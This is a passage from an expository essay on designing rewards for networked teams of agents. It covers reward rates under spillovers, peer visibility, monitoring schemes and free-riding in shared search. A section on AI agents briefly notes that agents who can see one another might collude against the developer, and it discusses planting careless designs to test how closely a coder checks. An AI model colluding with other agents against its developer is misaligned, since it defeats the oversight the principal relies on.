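and the scheme is then worth ½ ÷ [(1 − 2x) + rσ²(1 − x)²] per agent, which is the formula that Claveria-Mayol and colleagues derive for networks of this kind. The table is a calculation from the model, not a measurement. It sets rσ² at 1 and compares the best rate with 0.5, the best rate for agents without links.

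| x | Best rate | Value per agent at a rate of 0.5 | Value per agent at the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 1.07 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

If each link has a strength of 0.1, the first two links per agent add 0.15 to the scheme's value, and 0.13 of that comes even if the developer keeps the rate at 0.5. The next two links add another 0.49, and almost half of that comes from adjusting the rate. Adjusting the rate matters little at first because 0.5 is still close to the best rate, and the loss from a wrong rate grows with the square of the error.

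A sixth link per agent raises x above about 0.586, the limit beyond which the model has no best scheme. Just below this limit, the predicted values are enormous, which is better read as a sign that the model is no longer realistic than as a forecast.

The table also assumes that the developer collects the benefit of the links by lowering fixed pay. If the developer leaves the rate and fixed pay unchanged, it gets 0.31 per agent at x = 0.2 and 0.42 at x = 0.4, and the agents keep the rest. Under the best scheme at x = 0.4 with rewards based on individual results, each agent would have to pay the developer 1.02 to take part.

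If the developer can't charge such fees, redesign adds nothing in this network. The developer keeps a share 1 − α of an output proportional to α, so its gain is proportional to α(1 − α), which is largest at α = 0.5 however strong the positive links are. Redesign still helps a little when agents have unequal positions. In the earlier example where agent 2 affects agents 1 and 3, a developer that charges no fees gains 0.90 by paying everyone at 0.5 and 0.94 by using the best rates.

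A developer that trains its own agents doesn't need fees, because it pays nothing for a high score. If rσ² is set to zero and the cost of effort is treated as a computing bill, the value per agent is 0.50 without links. At x = 0.2, it rises to 0.78 with the old scores and 0.83 with the best scores. At x = 0.4, it is 1.39 with the old scores and 2.50 with the best scores.

Negative links reduce the value of a reward scheme, and Claveria-Mayol and colleagues note that the best network in this case has no links. At x = −0.5, agents on their old pay would each be 0.07 worse off than if they refused the job, so the developer has to raise their fixed pay. The developer may do better with fewer agents, because two agents linked at x = −0.5 are worth 0.24 together under equal rewards, while one of them working alone is worth 0.25.

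### Which links add most

When links are weak, their arrangement hardly matters. Claveria Mayol proves that, as λ rises from zero, the developer's gain at first grows in proportion to the links' total weight. With the costs and risk used here, each unit of weight adds about 0.5.

Indirect effects become noticeable as links get stronger. The next table shows the results of applying the best reward rates to three agents with two one-way links of strength 0.3.

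| Arrangement of the two links | Total value |
|---|---|
| No links | 0.75 |
| Two agents each affect the third | 1.18 |
| One agent affects the other two | 1.20 |
| A chain, in which 1 affects 2 and 2 affects 3 | 1.21 |
| Two agents affect each other and the third has no links | 1.37 |

The first three linked arrangements have values within 3% of one another. The mutual pair is worth more because each agent's extra effort comes back to it as help, which makes a further increase worthwhile.

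For networks with two-way links, Claveria-Mayol and colleagues split the value into separate patterns of effort. Each pattern is an eigenvector of the network table, meaning that passing it through the links changes its size but not its shape. The eigenvalue μ is the factor by which its size changes. The total value is

½ × the sum over patterns of w ÷ [(1 + rσ²)(1 − λμ)² − (λμ)²]

where w is large if the pattern has agents working hard together, and small if some agents' increases cancel out others' decreases. The weights w add up to the number of agents.

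If one pattern dominates, the value of a reward scheme rises with the largest eigenvalue and falls as influence becomes more uneven. For example, with five agents and λ at 0.2, the scheme is worth 4.46 on a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, and 4.08 on a star, where one agent is linked to the other four, although both networks have a largest eigenvalue of 2.

This comparison could mislead a developer who pays for each connection, because the ring has five links and the star has four. A ring of four agents, with the fifth left out, also has four links and is worth only 3.82. Claveria-Mayol and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the best networks are nested when links are costly. In a nested network, such as a star, anyone linked to a poorly connected agent is also linked to the better connected ones.

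Some other changes to the network do not affect what the scheme is worth. A scheme for ten agents is worth the same whether they form one ring or two separate rings of five, because each agent has two neighbours either way. If a developer splits ten agents into two divisions and links each agent to every agent in the other division, the scheme is worth most when the divisions are equal. With λ at 0.05, it is worth 4.71 with a five–five split and 3.81 with a two–eight split, though the equal split also has more links (25 rather than 16).

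All this assumes that a new link doesn't weaken the old ones. An agent with many contacts may pay less attention to each, and Claveria-Mayol and colleagues suggest weighting links to reflect this congestion. If each agent divides a fixed amount of attention among its contacts, x stays the same however many contacts it has, and extra links are worth nothing in a network of equals.

Instead of adding links, a developer might strengthen existing ones or make each agent's own work cheaper. Claveria-Mayol and colleagues compare these investments in random networks. If a unit of improvement costs the same either way, strengthening links is the better choice once agents have at least one link on average. Equal prices are a strong assumption, so a developer choosing between better communication and a more efficient model would need to know the actual prices.

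### Large populations

A developer with thousands of agents may not want to solve for every agent's reward. Alonso Alvarez and colleagues replace the list of agents with a continuous range of positions from 0 to 1. A function G(u, v) gives the strength with which output at position v raises the growth of output at position u. The agents don't mind risk, and the project runs from time 0 to time T. The best reward rate at time t for an agent at position u is

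Q(t, u) = 1 + ∫ₜᵀ ∫₀¹ G(v, u) Q(s, v) dv ds

The 1 is the reward for the agent's own output. The integral adds the growth that this output will cause elsewhere, valued at the rates of the agents who benefit. If all output starts at zero and agents could earn nothing outside the project, the value per agent is half the average of Q² across positions, added up over time. Without links, Q is always 1, so a project lasting one unit of time is worth 0.5 per agent.

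Alonso Alvarez and colleagues computed the value for four kinds of network, scaled so that the average agent's outward influence was 1 in each.

| Network | Variance of influence | Value per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours affect one another most | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| One hierarchy, in which higher agents affect lower ones | 0.31 | 1.53 |
| Four separate hierarchies of different strengths | 0.49 | 1.69 |
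| A small core affects everyone | 0.97 | 1.84 |

Links roughly triple the value of a reward scheme in every case. The value is highest when influence is concentrated in a small core, because the developer can aim strong rewards at the agents whose output spreads furthest. But the single hierarchy is worth less than the network of neighbours, even though its influence is much more uneven. It is also worth less than a network where everyone affects everyone equally, which is worth 1.60. This is because agents at the top of a hierarchy mostly help agents who have little influence to pass on. Alonso Alvarez and colleagues therefore warn against ranking networks only by how unevenly influence is distributed.

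In the network of equals, the value rises from 0.5 to 1.22 if the developer keeps every rate at 1 and resets fixed pay. Raising the rates early in the project, when output has the most time to spread, brings it to 1.60.

To apply the result to N agents, the developer uses the rates at positions 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. Alonso Alvarez and colleagues prove that the agents will accept these contracts, that their efforts will settle at a single equilibrium, and that the developer's loss compared with the exact solution is at most a constant divided by N. They suggest using the method when the particular agents keep changing but the pattern of interaction stays stable.

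The loss is smaller than their bound. They show that each rate is wrong by at most a constant divided by N, and in this model the loss from a wrong rate is proportional to the square of the error. Doubling the number of agents therefore cuts the upper limit on the loss to a quarter. If influence rises in proportion to position, with G(u, v) = 2v and T = 1, the rates designed for an infinite population lose less than 0.1% of the value even with ten agents.

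The model divides each agent's effect on each colleague by N, the number of agents. Adding agents therefore spreads the same influence over more colleagues, and the value per agent levels off as N grows. A developer whose agents keep their full effect on every colleague would need a different model.

### One reward for everyone

A simpler scheme gives the same contract to all agents, or to all agents with the same job. This loses no surplus if the agents who share a contract have equal positions in the network, as in a ring. If their positions differ, Claveria-Mayol and colleagues prove that, when links are weak or risk is large, the loss in total surplus is proportional to the sum, over all groups, of each group's size times the variance of outward centrality within it.

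In the example where agent 2 affects agents 1 and 3, the developer gains 1.20 from the best individual contracts when λ is 0.3 and rσ² is 1. If it must offer all three agents the same contract, based on the team's result, the best common rate is 0.60 and its gain falls to 1.08. About 0.09 of this loss arises because agent 2 works too little and the others bear too much risk for what their effort achieves.

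The remaining 0.03 goes to agents 1 and 3. Their work is easier than agent 2's because they receive help, but the common fixed payment has to be high enough to keep agent 2. If the developer writes one contract for agent 2 and another for agents 1 and 3, it loses nothing. The number of different contracts therefore matters less than whether agents are grouped by position.

Centrality is an imperfect guide to those groups when links are strong. In the earlier line of seven agents, agents 1 and 5 should have the same rate if there is no risk, even though agent 1 has more influence. In simulated random networks, however, Claveria-Mayol and colleagues found that the loss rose roughly linearly with the variance within groups, even outside the extreme cases their proof covers.

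A common reward may also be all that a developer can justify if it doesn't know who is linked to whom. Claveria-Mayol and colleagues consider two equal groups where the developer knows only how likely links are within and between groups. If the average network is used as an approximation, the best scheme pays everyone at the rate given by the first formula in this section, with d replaced by the expected number of links. The rate doesn't depend on whether those links are mostly within groups or between them.

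### Ignoring or mismeasuring the links

Dasaratha and colleagues compare the best division of a team reward with the division that would be best if there were no spillovers. They use the earlier team of two specialists, who achieve more alone, and two collaborators, who help others more. The chance of success is 1 − e^(−κY), where Y is the team's performance and κ sets how steeply the chance rises with Y. They report that the division that accounts for spillovers does significantly better, and that the gap becomes very large as κ increases.

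The gap is much smaller with the paper's stated parameters. At its spillover strength of 3, the blind scheme earns only about 1% to 3% less than the informed one when the model is solved at κ = 1, 3 and 10. Stronger spillovers make the gap much larger. At a strength of 10 and κ = 1, the blind scheme earns the developer 6.8% of the project's value, and the informed one earns 11.0%.

At a spillover strength of 3, the blind scheme gets the order of rewards right because the best scheme still rewards specialists more than collaborators. At a strength of 10, the best scheme rewards each collaborator over three times as much as each specialist, but the blind scheme rewards each specialist sixteen times as much as each collaborator. A developer can therefore often ignore weak spillovers, but needs some idea of their strength to know that they are weak.

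Measuring the links brings its own risk, because an error could lead the developer to move money the wrong way. Dasaratha and colleagues ask when a small transfer that looks profitable on the measured network is also profitable on the true one. It is safe when spillovers are moderate and the measurement is reasonably accurate. Suppose r is an upper limit on how strongly a change in effort carries over in each round of responses, and measurement error can shift that strength by at most ε. The error in the total response, over all rounds, is then at most

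ε ÷ [(1 − r)(1 − r − ε)]

When ε is 0.05, this is 0.11 for r = 0.3 and 1.67 for r = 0.8, so the same measurement error can do about fifteen times as much damage when spillovers are strong.

Small measurement errors are dangerous when a network consists of strong sub-teams with little or no connection between them. Take two separate pairs of agents, all equally productive at their current effort. In the first pair, each agent responds to one more unit of its partner's effort with 0.96 units of its own, and in the second pair with 0.93. An extra unit of effort then grows to 25 units in the first pair and about 14 in the second, so the developer should favour the first. If it measures 0.93 for the first pair and 0.96 for the second, an error of only 0.03 in each, it will move money to the wrong pair. If the true responses were 0.36 and 0.33, the totals would be 1.56 and 1.49 units, and confusing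 the two pairs would do little harm.

Strong spillovers are less of a problem if the sub-teams are well connected, because extra effort then spreads through one dominant pattern, whichever agent starts it. An error in measuring that pattern's strength makes every agent's effect look larger or smaller, but doesn't change whether a transfer between two agents helps. To check whether the sub-teams are well connected, Dasaratha and colleagues use the gap between the two largest eigenvalues. A larger gap means that the network is harder to divide into separate parts. In the example of the separate pairs, the gap is only 0.03.

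Errors are less of a problem in the large-population model. Alonso Alvarez and colleagues prove that the error in any agent's reward rate is at most a constant times the largest error in G. The constant depends on how strong the links are and how long the project lasts, but there is no threshold at which it becomes infinite, because effects have only a limited time to spread.

### Placing agents and choosing links

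A developer that can choose each agent's position should usually consider effort costs as well as influence. In Claveria Mayol's line of three agents, one has twice the effort costs of the others. With each link contributing 0.1 and rσ² at 1, the model gives a value of 2.97 with a low-cost agent in the middle and 2.37 with the high-cost agent there. Without links, the value is 1.58 in any order.

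A low-cost agent raises its effort more in response to help, and this larger effort then helps its neighbours more. In the better arrangement, one of the two links joins the two low-cost agents, who can each make good use of the other's effort. This is an example, not a general theorem, so a developer with a more complicated network would have to compare the arrangements directly.

The developer may want links that the agents don't. Dasaratha and colleagues prove that, in their model of a single team reward with equally productive agents, strengthening a link never lowers the developer's payoff. It can lower an agent's payoff, as the earlier three-agent example showed. The table gives everyone's expected gain in that example, as a percentage of the project's value, when the link between agents 2 and 3 gets stronger.

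| | Link strength 0.2 | Link strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Agent 1 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Agent 2 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Agent 3 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

Agents 1 and 2 both lose, although the link doesn't involve agent 1. The developer and agent 3 together gain more than agents 1 and 2 lose, so they could compensate them, but the scheme includes no payment for agreeing to a link.

The developer could instead promise to leave the rewards alone. Every agent would then benefit from a stronger link, and the developer would still get the first of the two gains. The problem is different in the risk model, where the developer resets each agent's fixed pay until the agent is no better off than it would be elsewhere. Agents then have no reason to object to a link or to build one. A developer that relies on outside firms to set up the links may therefore do better to let them keep part of the value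 the links add.

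## What changes when agents can see each other's work?

In the models so far, links changed how difficult an agent's work is or what its effort achieves. A link can also matter just by letting one agent see how hard another is working. The supermarket cashiers worked faster when fast colleagues could see them, apparently because of social pressure. But being seen can also motivate agents who don't care what others think, provided they share a reward and those who see them can respond.

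In *Co-location and Incentives* (2006), later published as *Transparency and incentives among peers* (2010), Winter modelled whether moving workers from private offices into shared rooms makes them cheaper to motivate. In the model, agents decide in turn whether to work, at a cost of c, or shirk, at no cost. Some see what certain earlier agents chose. The developer sees only whether the project succeeds, and wants to promise the smallest rewards for success that make it an equilibrium for everyone to work.

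### The least reward for each agent

Suppose every agent works unless it sees somebody shirk. If the designer shirks, a coder who sees this shirks too, and so does a tester who sees the coder. An agent that considers shirking therefore has to compare two chances of success. One is p(all), the chance if everyone works. The other, p(rest), is the chance if the agent stops and so does everyone who sees it, directly or through others. With a promised reward of v, it works if

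v × p(all) − c ≥ v × p(rest)

The least reward that satisfies this is

v = c ÷ [p(all) − p(rest)]

The developer can't promise an agent less than this. Shirking can only change the behaviour of agents who learn of it, so an agent who shirks can lower the chance of success by at most p(all) − p(rest). An agent promised less would gain by shirking even if every agent who learned of it stopped working in response.

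For example, suppose three agents each have an effort cost of 1. The project is certain to succeed if all three work, and each agent that shirks halves the chance of success.

| Who sees whom | First agent | Second agent | Third agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees anyone | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| The second and third see the first | 1.14 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 5.14 |
| The third sees the first and second | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 4.67 |
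| The second sees the first, and the third sees the second | 1.14 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 4.48 |

If no agent can see another's work, one agent shirking lowers the chance of success from 1 to ½, so each agent needs a reward of 1 ÷ ½ = 2. In the chain on the bottom row, if the first agent shirks, the other two do too, and the chance falls to ⅛. A reward of 1 ÷ ⅞ ≈ 1.14 is therefore enough for the first agent. The third agent always needs 2 because no agent acts after it.

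The developer saves more in longer chains. Ten agents who can't see one another's work need total rewards of 20, while ten in a chain need 11.6, not much more than the 10 that would cover their effort.

### Why indirect sight is enough

If the third agent in the chain could also see the first, the developer could not lower the total reward further. When the first agent shirks, the second stops working, and the third stops because it sees the second stop. Winter proves that the total reward depends only on which agents can learn of one another's shirking, whether directly or through other agents.

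So no network lets the developer set lower total rewards than a chain does. Agents can see only choices that others have already made, so the most any network can do is let news of shirking reach every later agent. A chain of ten agents does this with nine links, whereas letting every agent see all the earlier ones directly would take 45.

Winter also considers agents who see each earlier agent only with some probability, and shows that the total reward falls as this probability rises. In the example with three agents, a 50% chance of seeing each earlier agent lowers the total from 6 to 4.96, which achieves about two-thirds of the saving from a chain.

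### The order of work

Every linked arrangement in the table has two links, but the amount the developer must promise differs. Suppose the coder works closely enough with the designer and the tester to see their work or have them see its own, while the designer and tester never see each other's work. The developer must promise 5.14 if the coder works first, 4.67 if it works last, and 4.48 if it works second.

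In *Network-based peer monitoring design*, Lu and Song (2025) study a principal who chooses both the agents' rewards and the order in which they work. They find that when efforts are complements, making an agent's actions more visible lowers the cost of motivating that agent, but each increase in visibility lowers it by less. In the table, one observer cuts an agent's reward from 2 to 1.33, and a second cuts it only to 1.14. A principal who can't make everyone more visible therefore has reason to spread visibility among the agents. Lu and Song also derive properties of the best order for several typical networks and rank those networks by total cost and by a measure of stability.

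The best order isn't always obvious. Suppose one of five agents is linked to the other four, and those four have no links to each other. Under the same assumptions as before, Winter's formula gives a total reward of 9.03 if the central agent works first and 7.33 if it works last. The total is lowest, at 6.76, if it works fourth, where it can see the first three agents' work and the fifth can see its work.

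### Would agents carry out the threat?

The designer works for a smaller reward because the coder would stop if the designer stopped. That threat is credible only if stopping would be in the coder's interest, so we need to check that it would be.

In the chain, the coder is promised 1.33 if the project succeeds. If the designer has shirked and the coder works anyway, the tester works too, because it sees only the coder. The chance of success is then ½, so the coder expects 0.67 minus its effort cost of 1, a loss of 0.33. If the coder shirks, the tester also shirks, the chance of success is ⅛, and the coder expects 0.17. Because the agents' efforts are complements, the coder does better to shirk when the designer has shirked, and the designer should believe its threat to do so.

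Suppose three agents are hunting for the same bug. Each finds it with probability ½ if it works and never finds it if it shirks, so the chance that at least one finds it is 87.5% if all three work and 75% if two do. An agent that can't affect the others adds 12.5 percentage points by working, so it needs a promise of 1 ÷ 0.125 = 8 to cover its effort cost of 1. For a chain, Winter's formula gives the first two agents promises of 1.14 and 2.67, but 2.67 is too little for the second agent here. If the third agent has a promise of 8 and sees the second shirk, it still works, because its effort now adds 25 points instead of 12.5, which brings it an extra 2 on average for a cost of 1. The second agent can predict this, so it shirks unless it is also promised 8.

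Winter generalizes the point by ruling out weakly dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. When the agents' efforts are complements, the formula still gives the lowest rewards that suffice. When they are substitutes, every agent needs as large a reward as it would if no agent could see another's work, whatever the network.

Whether agents can see each other's work affects which agents a developer should group together. Suppose a developer commissions two rival versions of a program, each from its own designer and coder, and needs at least one version to work. Each stage succeeds 80% of the time if the agent makes an effort and 40% if it doesn't, and effort costs each agent 1. If each coder sees the effort of the designer on the same version, promised rewards totalling 28.9 are enough to motivate all four agents. If instead one designer sees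 the other's effort and one coder sees the other's, the total is 34.7, the same as when no agent sees another's effort. Winter therefore recommends teams that handle one product from start to finish over teams of people who all do the same job.

In Winter's model no two agents can see each other's effort, because one of them must decide first. Li and Xiong's *Incentives in Networked Teams* makes this possible by splitting the work into two stages. Agents first choose how much effort to put into preparation, then see what their contacts did and decide whether to continue. The main result is similar to Winter's. When efforts are substitutes, the network makes no difference, and incentives depend only on how many agents are active. When efforts are complements, the network matters. A horizontal team is best if an agent's total compensation rises with an extra contact, and a hierarchy is best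 if it falls.

### Good and bad chain reactions

When agents' efforts are complements, letting them see each other's work can also prevent the coordination failure in Winter's 2004 example, where both agents may idle because each expects the other to. If the others can see what the first agent does, it can lead them to work by working itself. *Peer Transparency in Teams* (Bag and Pepito, 2012) found a similar benefit when two players with complementary efforts invest over two rounds. There can be several equilibria when the players can't see each other's effort, and letting them see it removes the worse ones.

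A developer can also remove the bad equilibrium by letting agents check on one another. Park and Song (2025), in *Non-Monitoring Monitoring in Teams*, add a large bonus for reporting a colleague who shirked, which the principal pays only if the project succeeds. An agent who suspects a colleague then wants to investigate, and also to work so that the project succeeds. Shirking is no longer worthwhile, so everyone works, nobody investigates and the principal never pays the bonus.

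Suppose two agents each have an effort cost of 1, and each agent who shirks halves the chance of success. Under Park and Song's scheme, wages just above 2 each are enough to get both to work, while the unequal wages promised in Winter's 2004 scheme would total 6. But Park and Song's scheme depends on agents being able to find proof of shirking, and it may be hard to prove that an agent chose a set of tests carelessly.

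Chain reactions also make accidents more damaging. If a technical fault stops the designer from doing its work, the chance of success falls to ½ when no other agent can see the failure and to ⅛ in a chain. A developer with a valuable project and unreliable agents may therefore prefer to pay the higher rewards. Agents who can see and respond to one another may also find it easier to collude against the developer.

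### Should the developer still check the work itself?

In Winter's model, agents never tell the developer what they see. One might therefore expect the developer to need its own checks as much as before. Gershkov and Winter (2014), in *Formal vs. Informal Monitoring in Teams*, show that this is wrong under complements. In their model the principal can buy a signal of each agent's effort, which is correct with probability π and costs more as π rises. The best scheme pays an agent only if the project succeeds and the signal indicates effort. If P is the chance of success when everyone works and Q is the chance when this agent shirks, the agent's expected pay is

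c ÷ [1 − (Q ÷ P) × (1 − π) ÷ π]

In the chain of three agents, a signal that is 80% accurate lowers expected pay from 1.14 to 1.03 for the first agent, from 1.33 to 1.07 for the second and from 2.00 to 1.14 for the third. The principal gains most by checking the last agent, whose work no colleague can respond to. Gershkov and Winter prove that when agents are similar and their efforts are complementary, the principal should generally check later agents more closely. As agents become more likely to see one another's work, the principal should check all but the last agent less closely.

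For the bug hunters, the same signal reduces each agent's expected pay from 7.00 to 1.27, regardless of what they can see of each other's work. Gershkov and Winter conclude that substitutes should be checked more closely than complements. The abstract of the published article, *Formal versus informal monitoring in teams* (2015), states the opposite, but the proof in the manuscript supports closer checking for substitutes.

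A developer might do better still by asking agents about one another. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) studies agents who each investigate a different question. An agent who works learns the answer, while one who shirks can only guess. Related questions tend to have the same answer, so the principal can pay an agent when its answer matches a colleague's. But the colleague's answer is informative only if the colleague worked.

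Suppose effort costs an agent 1 and a guess matches half the time. The principal knows the answer to one core question. The first agent's true answer matches it 90% of the time, so a payment of 2.5 for a match makes effort worthwhile, and the principal expects to pay 2.25. The second agent's true answer matches the first agent's 90% of the time but the principal's only 82% of the time. To motivate the second agent, the principal expects to pay 2.56 if it compares that agent's answer with the principal's own, and 2.25 if it compares it with the first agent's.

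Ichihashi and colleagues look for the cheapest contract under which every agent works without having to trust the others to coordinate. The result is again a chain, in which the principal uses its own knowledge to check the agent with the most closely related task, then uses that agent's answer to check the next, and so on. Letting agents check each other would cost less, but each might then shirk because it expected the other to. The chain also gives the principal a reason to assign tasks that are too similar, because checking agents costs less when their questions are close together.

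### Evidence from the laboratory

Steiger and Zultan (2011), in *See No Evil*, tested the effect of seeing others' decisions on 384 students in groups of four. In each of 12 rounds, members decided in turn whether to contribute to a joint project at a cost of 650 points. In some groups they saw no earlier decisions, in others only the decision just before their own, and in the rest all earlier decisions.

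In half the groups, contributions were complements. The first contribution raised the project's output by 10 units and the fourth by 190. Each unit earned every member 4 or 5 points, depending on their place in the order, so members gained by contributing if everyone else did, but not by contributing alone. In the other groups, each contribution added 80 units, so a member always lost by contributing, although everyone was better off if all four contributed.

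| Share of members who contributed | No sight | Chain | Full sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements, rounds 1–6 | 62% | 69% | 57% |
| Complements, rounds 7–12 | 44% | 79% | 76% |
| Fixed return, rounds 1–6 | 54% | 62% | 52% |
| Fixed return, rounds 7–12 | 47% | 55% | 42% |

Under complements, sight made a large difference once people had some experience. Groups in which only some members contributed at first tended to reach full cooperation if they could see earlier decisions, and to stop contributing if they couldn't. With 16 groups in each condition, the chain's advantage over no sight in the later rounds was statistically significant at the 5% level, while full sight's advantage was significant only at the 10% level.

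The chain worked partly because the third and fourth members were, rightly, more likely to believe that earlier members had contributed if they saw that the person just before them had.

With a fixed return, the three conditions did not differ significantly overall, but a member's place in the order mattered. The first two members contributed more in a chain than with no sight, and the last two contributed more in a chain than with full sight. Under full sight, everyone who acts later sees a refusal to contribute. In a chain, only the next member sees it, and can hide it from the rest by contributing. In Winter's theory, a chain and full sight are equally good because nobody shirks in equilibrium. If agents sometimes shirk, it may be better for them to see less of each other's work.

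The first member received 4 points per unit of output in every condition, so the experiment doesn't show that sight lets a developer set lower rewards. By Winter's formula, that member needed only about 2 points in a chain and 3.4 with no sight. Full cooperation was therefore an equilibrium under complements even without sight, and sight helped by improving coordination.

### What an AI agent would need

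Agents in Winter's model see each other's effort accurately, but an AI coder that reads a design file sees only the designer's output. A short design may mean that the designer was careless or that the problem was simple. If the coder can't tell which, its response gives the designer no reason to work harder. Mistaken suspicion also lowers the chance of success. In the chain of three, if the coder misjudged one careful design in ten and stopped, the tester would stop too, and the chance of success would fall from 100% to 92.5%.

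The theory also needs the coder's effort to depend on what it sees. Many language models may do the opposite of what the theory needs and repair a bad design. Claude Fable 5, which nearly always paid to protect its partner in Malenfant's scripted test, might repair the design even if that left it worse off. This would help the project in the short run, but a designer that wanted to save effort could then leave the hard parts to the coder.

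Training could teach the coder to respond as in Winter's model if its score depended on the joint result and included a penalty for computing. However, the coder would have to encounter careless designs during training, and the designer would have to be careless often enough to learn the consequences. Once both agents worked reliably, neither would get much more of this practice, so the developer might have to plant careless designs to maintain the coder's response.

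Both agents' rewards also need to depend on the joint result. A coder rewarded for passing its own tests has no reason to stop when the design is poor, and a designer scored separately on its document loses nothing if the coder does stop. A developer that trains its own agents can easily give them a joint score, but it doesn't spend money on scores, so it gains nothing by lowering the total from 6 to 4.48. It would usually prefer that the coder send a careless design back rather than give up on the project. The lower total is more useful to a developer that pays outside firms when the customer accepts the program.

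Before reducing what it pays the designer's firm, such a developer could give the coder some deliberately careless designs and measure how much checking it does. If the coder works as hard as before, the developer should pay the designer as though nobody could see its work. In the example, that means promising 2 instead of 1.14.

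## What changes when agents share what they discover?

An agent that can see a colleague's work may also be able to use what the colleague finds. But an agent has less reason to search for an answer it expects to get from another agent, so sharing discoveries makes the agents' searches substitutes.

Suppose an answer is worth 10 to each agent, and each search an agent makes reduces its reward by 1 and finds the answer with probability 0.3. An agent on its own gains 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 on average by searching. If it has four neighbours who all search and share what they find, its own search helps it only when all four fail, which happens with probability 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24. Searching then changes its reward by 0.24 × 0.3 × 10 − 1 on average, a loss of about 0.28.

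When agents share what they find, the same search is worth more to the group. It raises the chance that anyone finds the answer by 7.2 percentage points, and the answer is worth 50 in total because all five agents can use it. The search therefore adds 3.60, compared with 3 when the agent works alone. The developer can restore the incentive to search by giving a finder's bonus to every agent that finds the answer. The bonus must add an average of 0.28 per search, and a search succeeds 30% of the time, so a bonus of 0.28 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.93, is just enough.

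Without the bonus, an agent with three searching neighbours still gains 0.03 by searching, so four agents search and the fifth free-rides. The group's net gain is 34.0, compared with 36.6 if all five search and share, and 10 if all five search without sharing. Sharing is therefore well worth having here, despite the free-riding. The loss from free-riding is larger in a bigger group. If 100 agents share everything, still only four search, and they find the answer 76% of the time. Sixteen searches would be best for that group, and would find it 99.7% of the time.

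A developer that trains its own agents could instead score each one on the whole group's gain, with a deduction for its own search. Searching would then add 2.60 to an agent's expected score. But luck changes the group's result by about 19 in a typical attempt, so training would need many attempts to detect the 3.60 that one search adds to that result. A finder's bonus depends on the agent's own result, which makes it easier for the agent to learn that searching raises its score.

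### Who searches in a network

If discoveries travel only along links, an agent's position in the network affects whether it searches at all. *Public goods in networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2007) studies agents who benefit from their own effort and that of their direct neighbours. Each agent wants this combined effort to reach e*, the level beyond which more effort isn't worthwhile. An agent makes up any shortfall left by its neighbours, and does nothing if they already supply e* or more.

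Every network has an equilibrium in which some agents, the specialists, each supply e* and the rest free-ride. Here e* is the amount an agent would supply if it had no neighbours. No two specialists are neighbours, and every free-rider is next to at least one specialist. A star of four agents, with one in the centre linked to the other three, has exactly two equilibria. *Network Structure and Strategic Investments* (Rosenkranz and Weitzel, 2011) works out the payoffs when an agent that can draw on a total of x units gains 72.13 × ln(1 + x) and loses 36.07 for each unit it supplies itself, which makes e* equal to 1.

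| Who searches | Centre's payoff | Each outer agent's payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The centre | 13.9 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| The three outer agents | 100.0 | 13.9 | 35.5 |

The group does better when the centre searches, since one search then serves everybody, but that equilibrium is unstable. *Play on networks 1* (2005), a set of lecture slides on the model, explains why. If the centre does slightly less, all three outer agents make up the shortfall. The centre then receives three times what it cut, so it cuts further. When the outer agents search, a small lapse by one of them still leaves the centre with more than it needs, so nothing changes. In general, an equilibrium is stable only if every agent is either a specialist or a free-rider and each free-rider has at least two specialists as neighbours. *Strategic Interaction and Networks* (Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours, 2011) extends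 the analysis to a wider class of games and finds that stable equilibria in loosely connected networks always leave some agents idle.

Rosenkranz and Weitzel tested the model on 300 students in groups of four. Groups rarely settled on an equilibrium, but did so much more often than chance would predict. Students with more neighbours invested less and earned more, as in the stable equilibrium of the star network.

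Both equilibria fall far short of the best outcome for the star. The group would gain most if the centre supplied 7 units and the others none, for an average payoff of 86.9. The centre won't do this without a reward, because its seventh unit is worth only 9.02 to it. That unit is worth the same to each of its three neighbours, so a reward of 27.05 per unit would make the centre take their benefit into account. This reward also removes the bad equilibrium, since the centre would keep searching even if the outer agents searched. A developer can therefore improve the group's result a lot by rewarding only the centre, provided it can measure how much the centre searches.

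A new link can make free-riding worse. Suppose the centres of two such stars are both searching, and a developer links them. One centre can now rely on the other and stop, but its three outer agents aren't linked to the other centre, so they have to search for themselves. With the payoffs above, the link lowers the value of the best equilibrium for the eight agents from 327.9 to 321.8. Bramoullé and Kranton conclude that overall welfare can be higher when a network is missing some links.

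### When the search may be hopeless

Agents often don't know whether there is anything to find. Each failed search makes everyone who hears of it more pessimistic, and an agent has to decide when to give up. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) models this choice. Each agent divides its time between a safe method with a known payoff and a risky one that is either good for all of them or useless for all of them. A good risky method pays off at random moments, and the first success proves that it is good. Each agent sees everything the others do.

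If N agents cooperate, they should keep trying the risky method until their belief that it is good falls to

μs ÷ [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs]

where s is the payoff rate of the safe method, g is that of a good risky method, and μ is the agents' discount rate divided by the rate of successes. Suppose s, g and μ are 1, 2 and 1. A single agent should give up when its belief falls to 33%, while a group of five should continue down to 14%, because five agents would benefit from a success.

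Self-interested agents give up sooner than cooperating ones. Keller and colleagues prove that there is only one symmetric equilibrium, in which the group gives up when its belief falls to 33%, however many agents it has. If the five start with a belief of 60%, they discover a good method 67% of the time, compared with 89% if they cooperate. They also slow down before they give up, because each would rather let the others run the remaining trials.

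Agents can do better by taking turns. If they switch roles a limited number of times, one agent must take the last turn, and it has no reason to continue past the point where it would stop alone. But if the turns keep getting shorter and there is no last turn, the group can get close to the efficient number of trials, though it completes them too slowly. If an agent skips its turn, the others remain too optimistic to start theirs, so it loses the benefit of their search.

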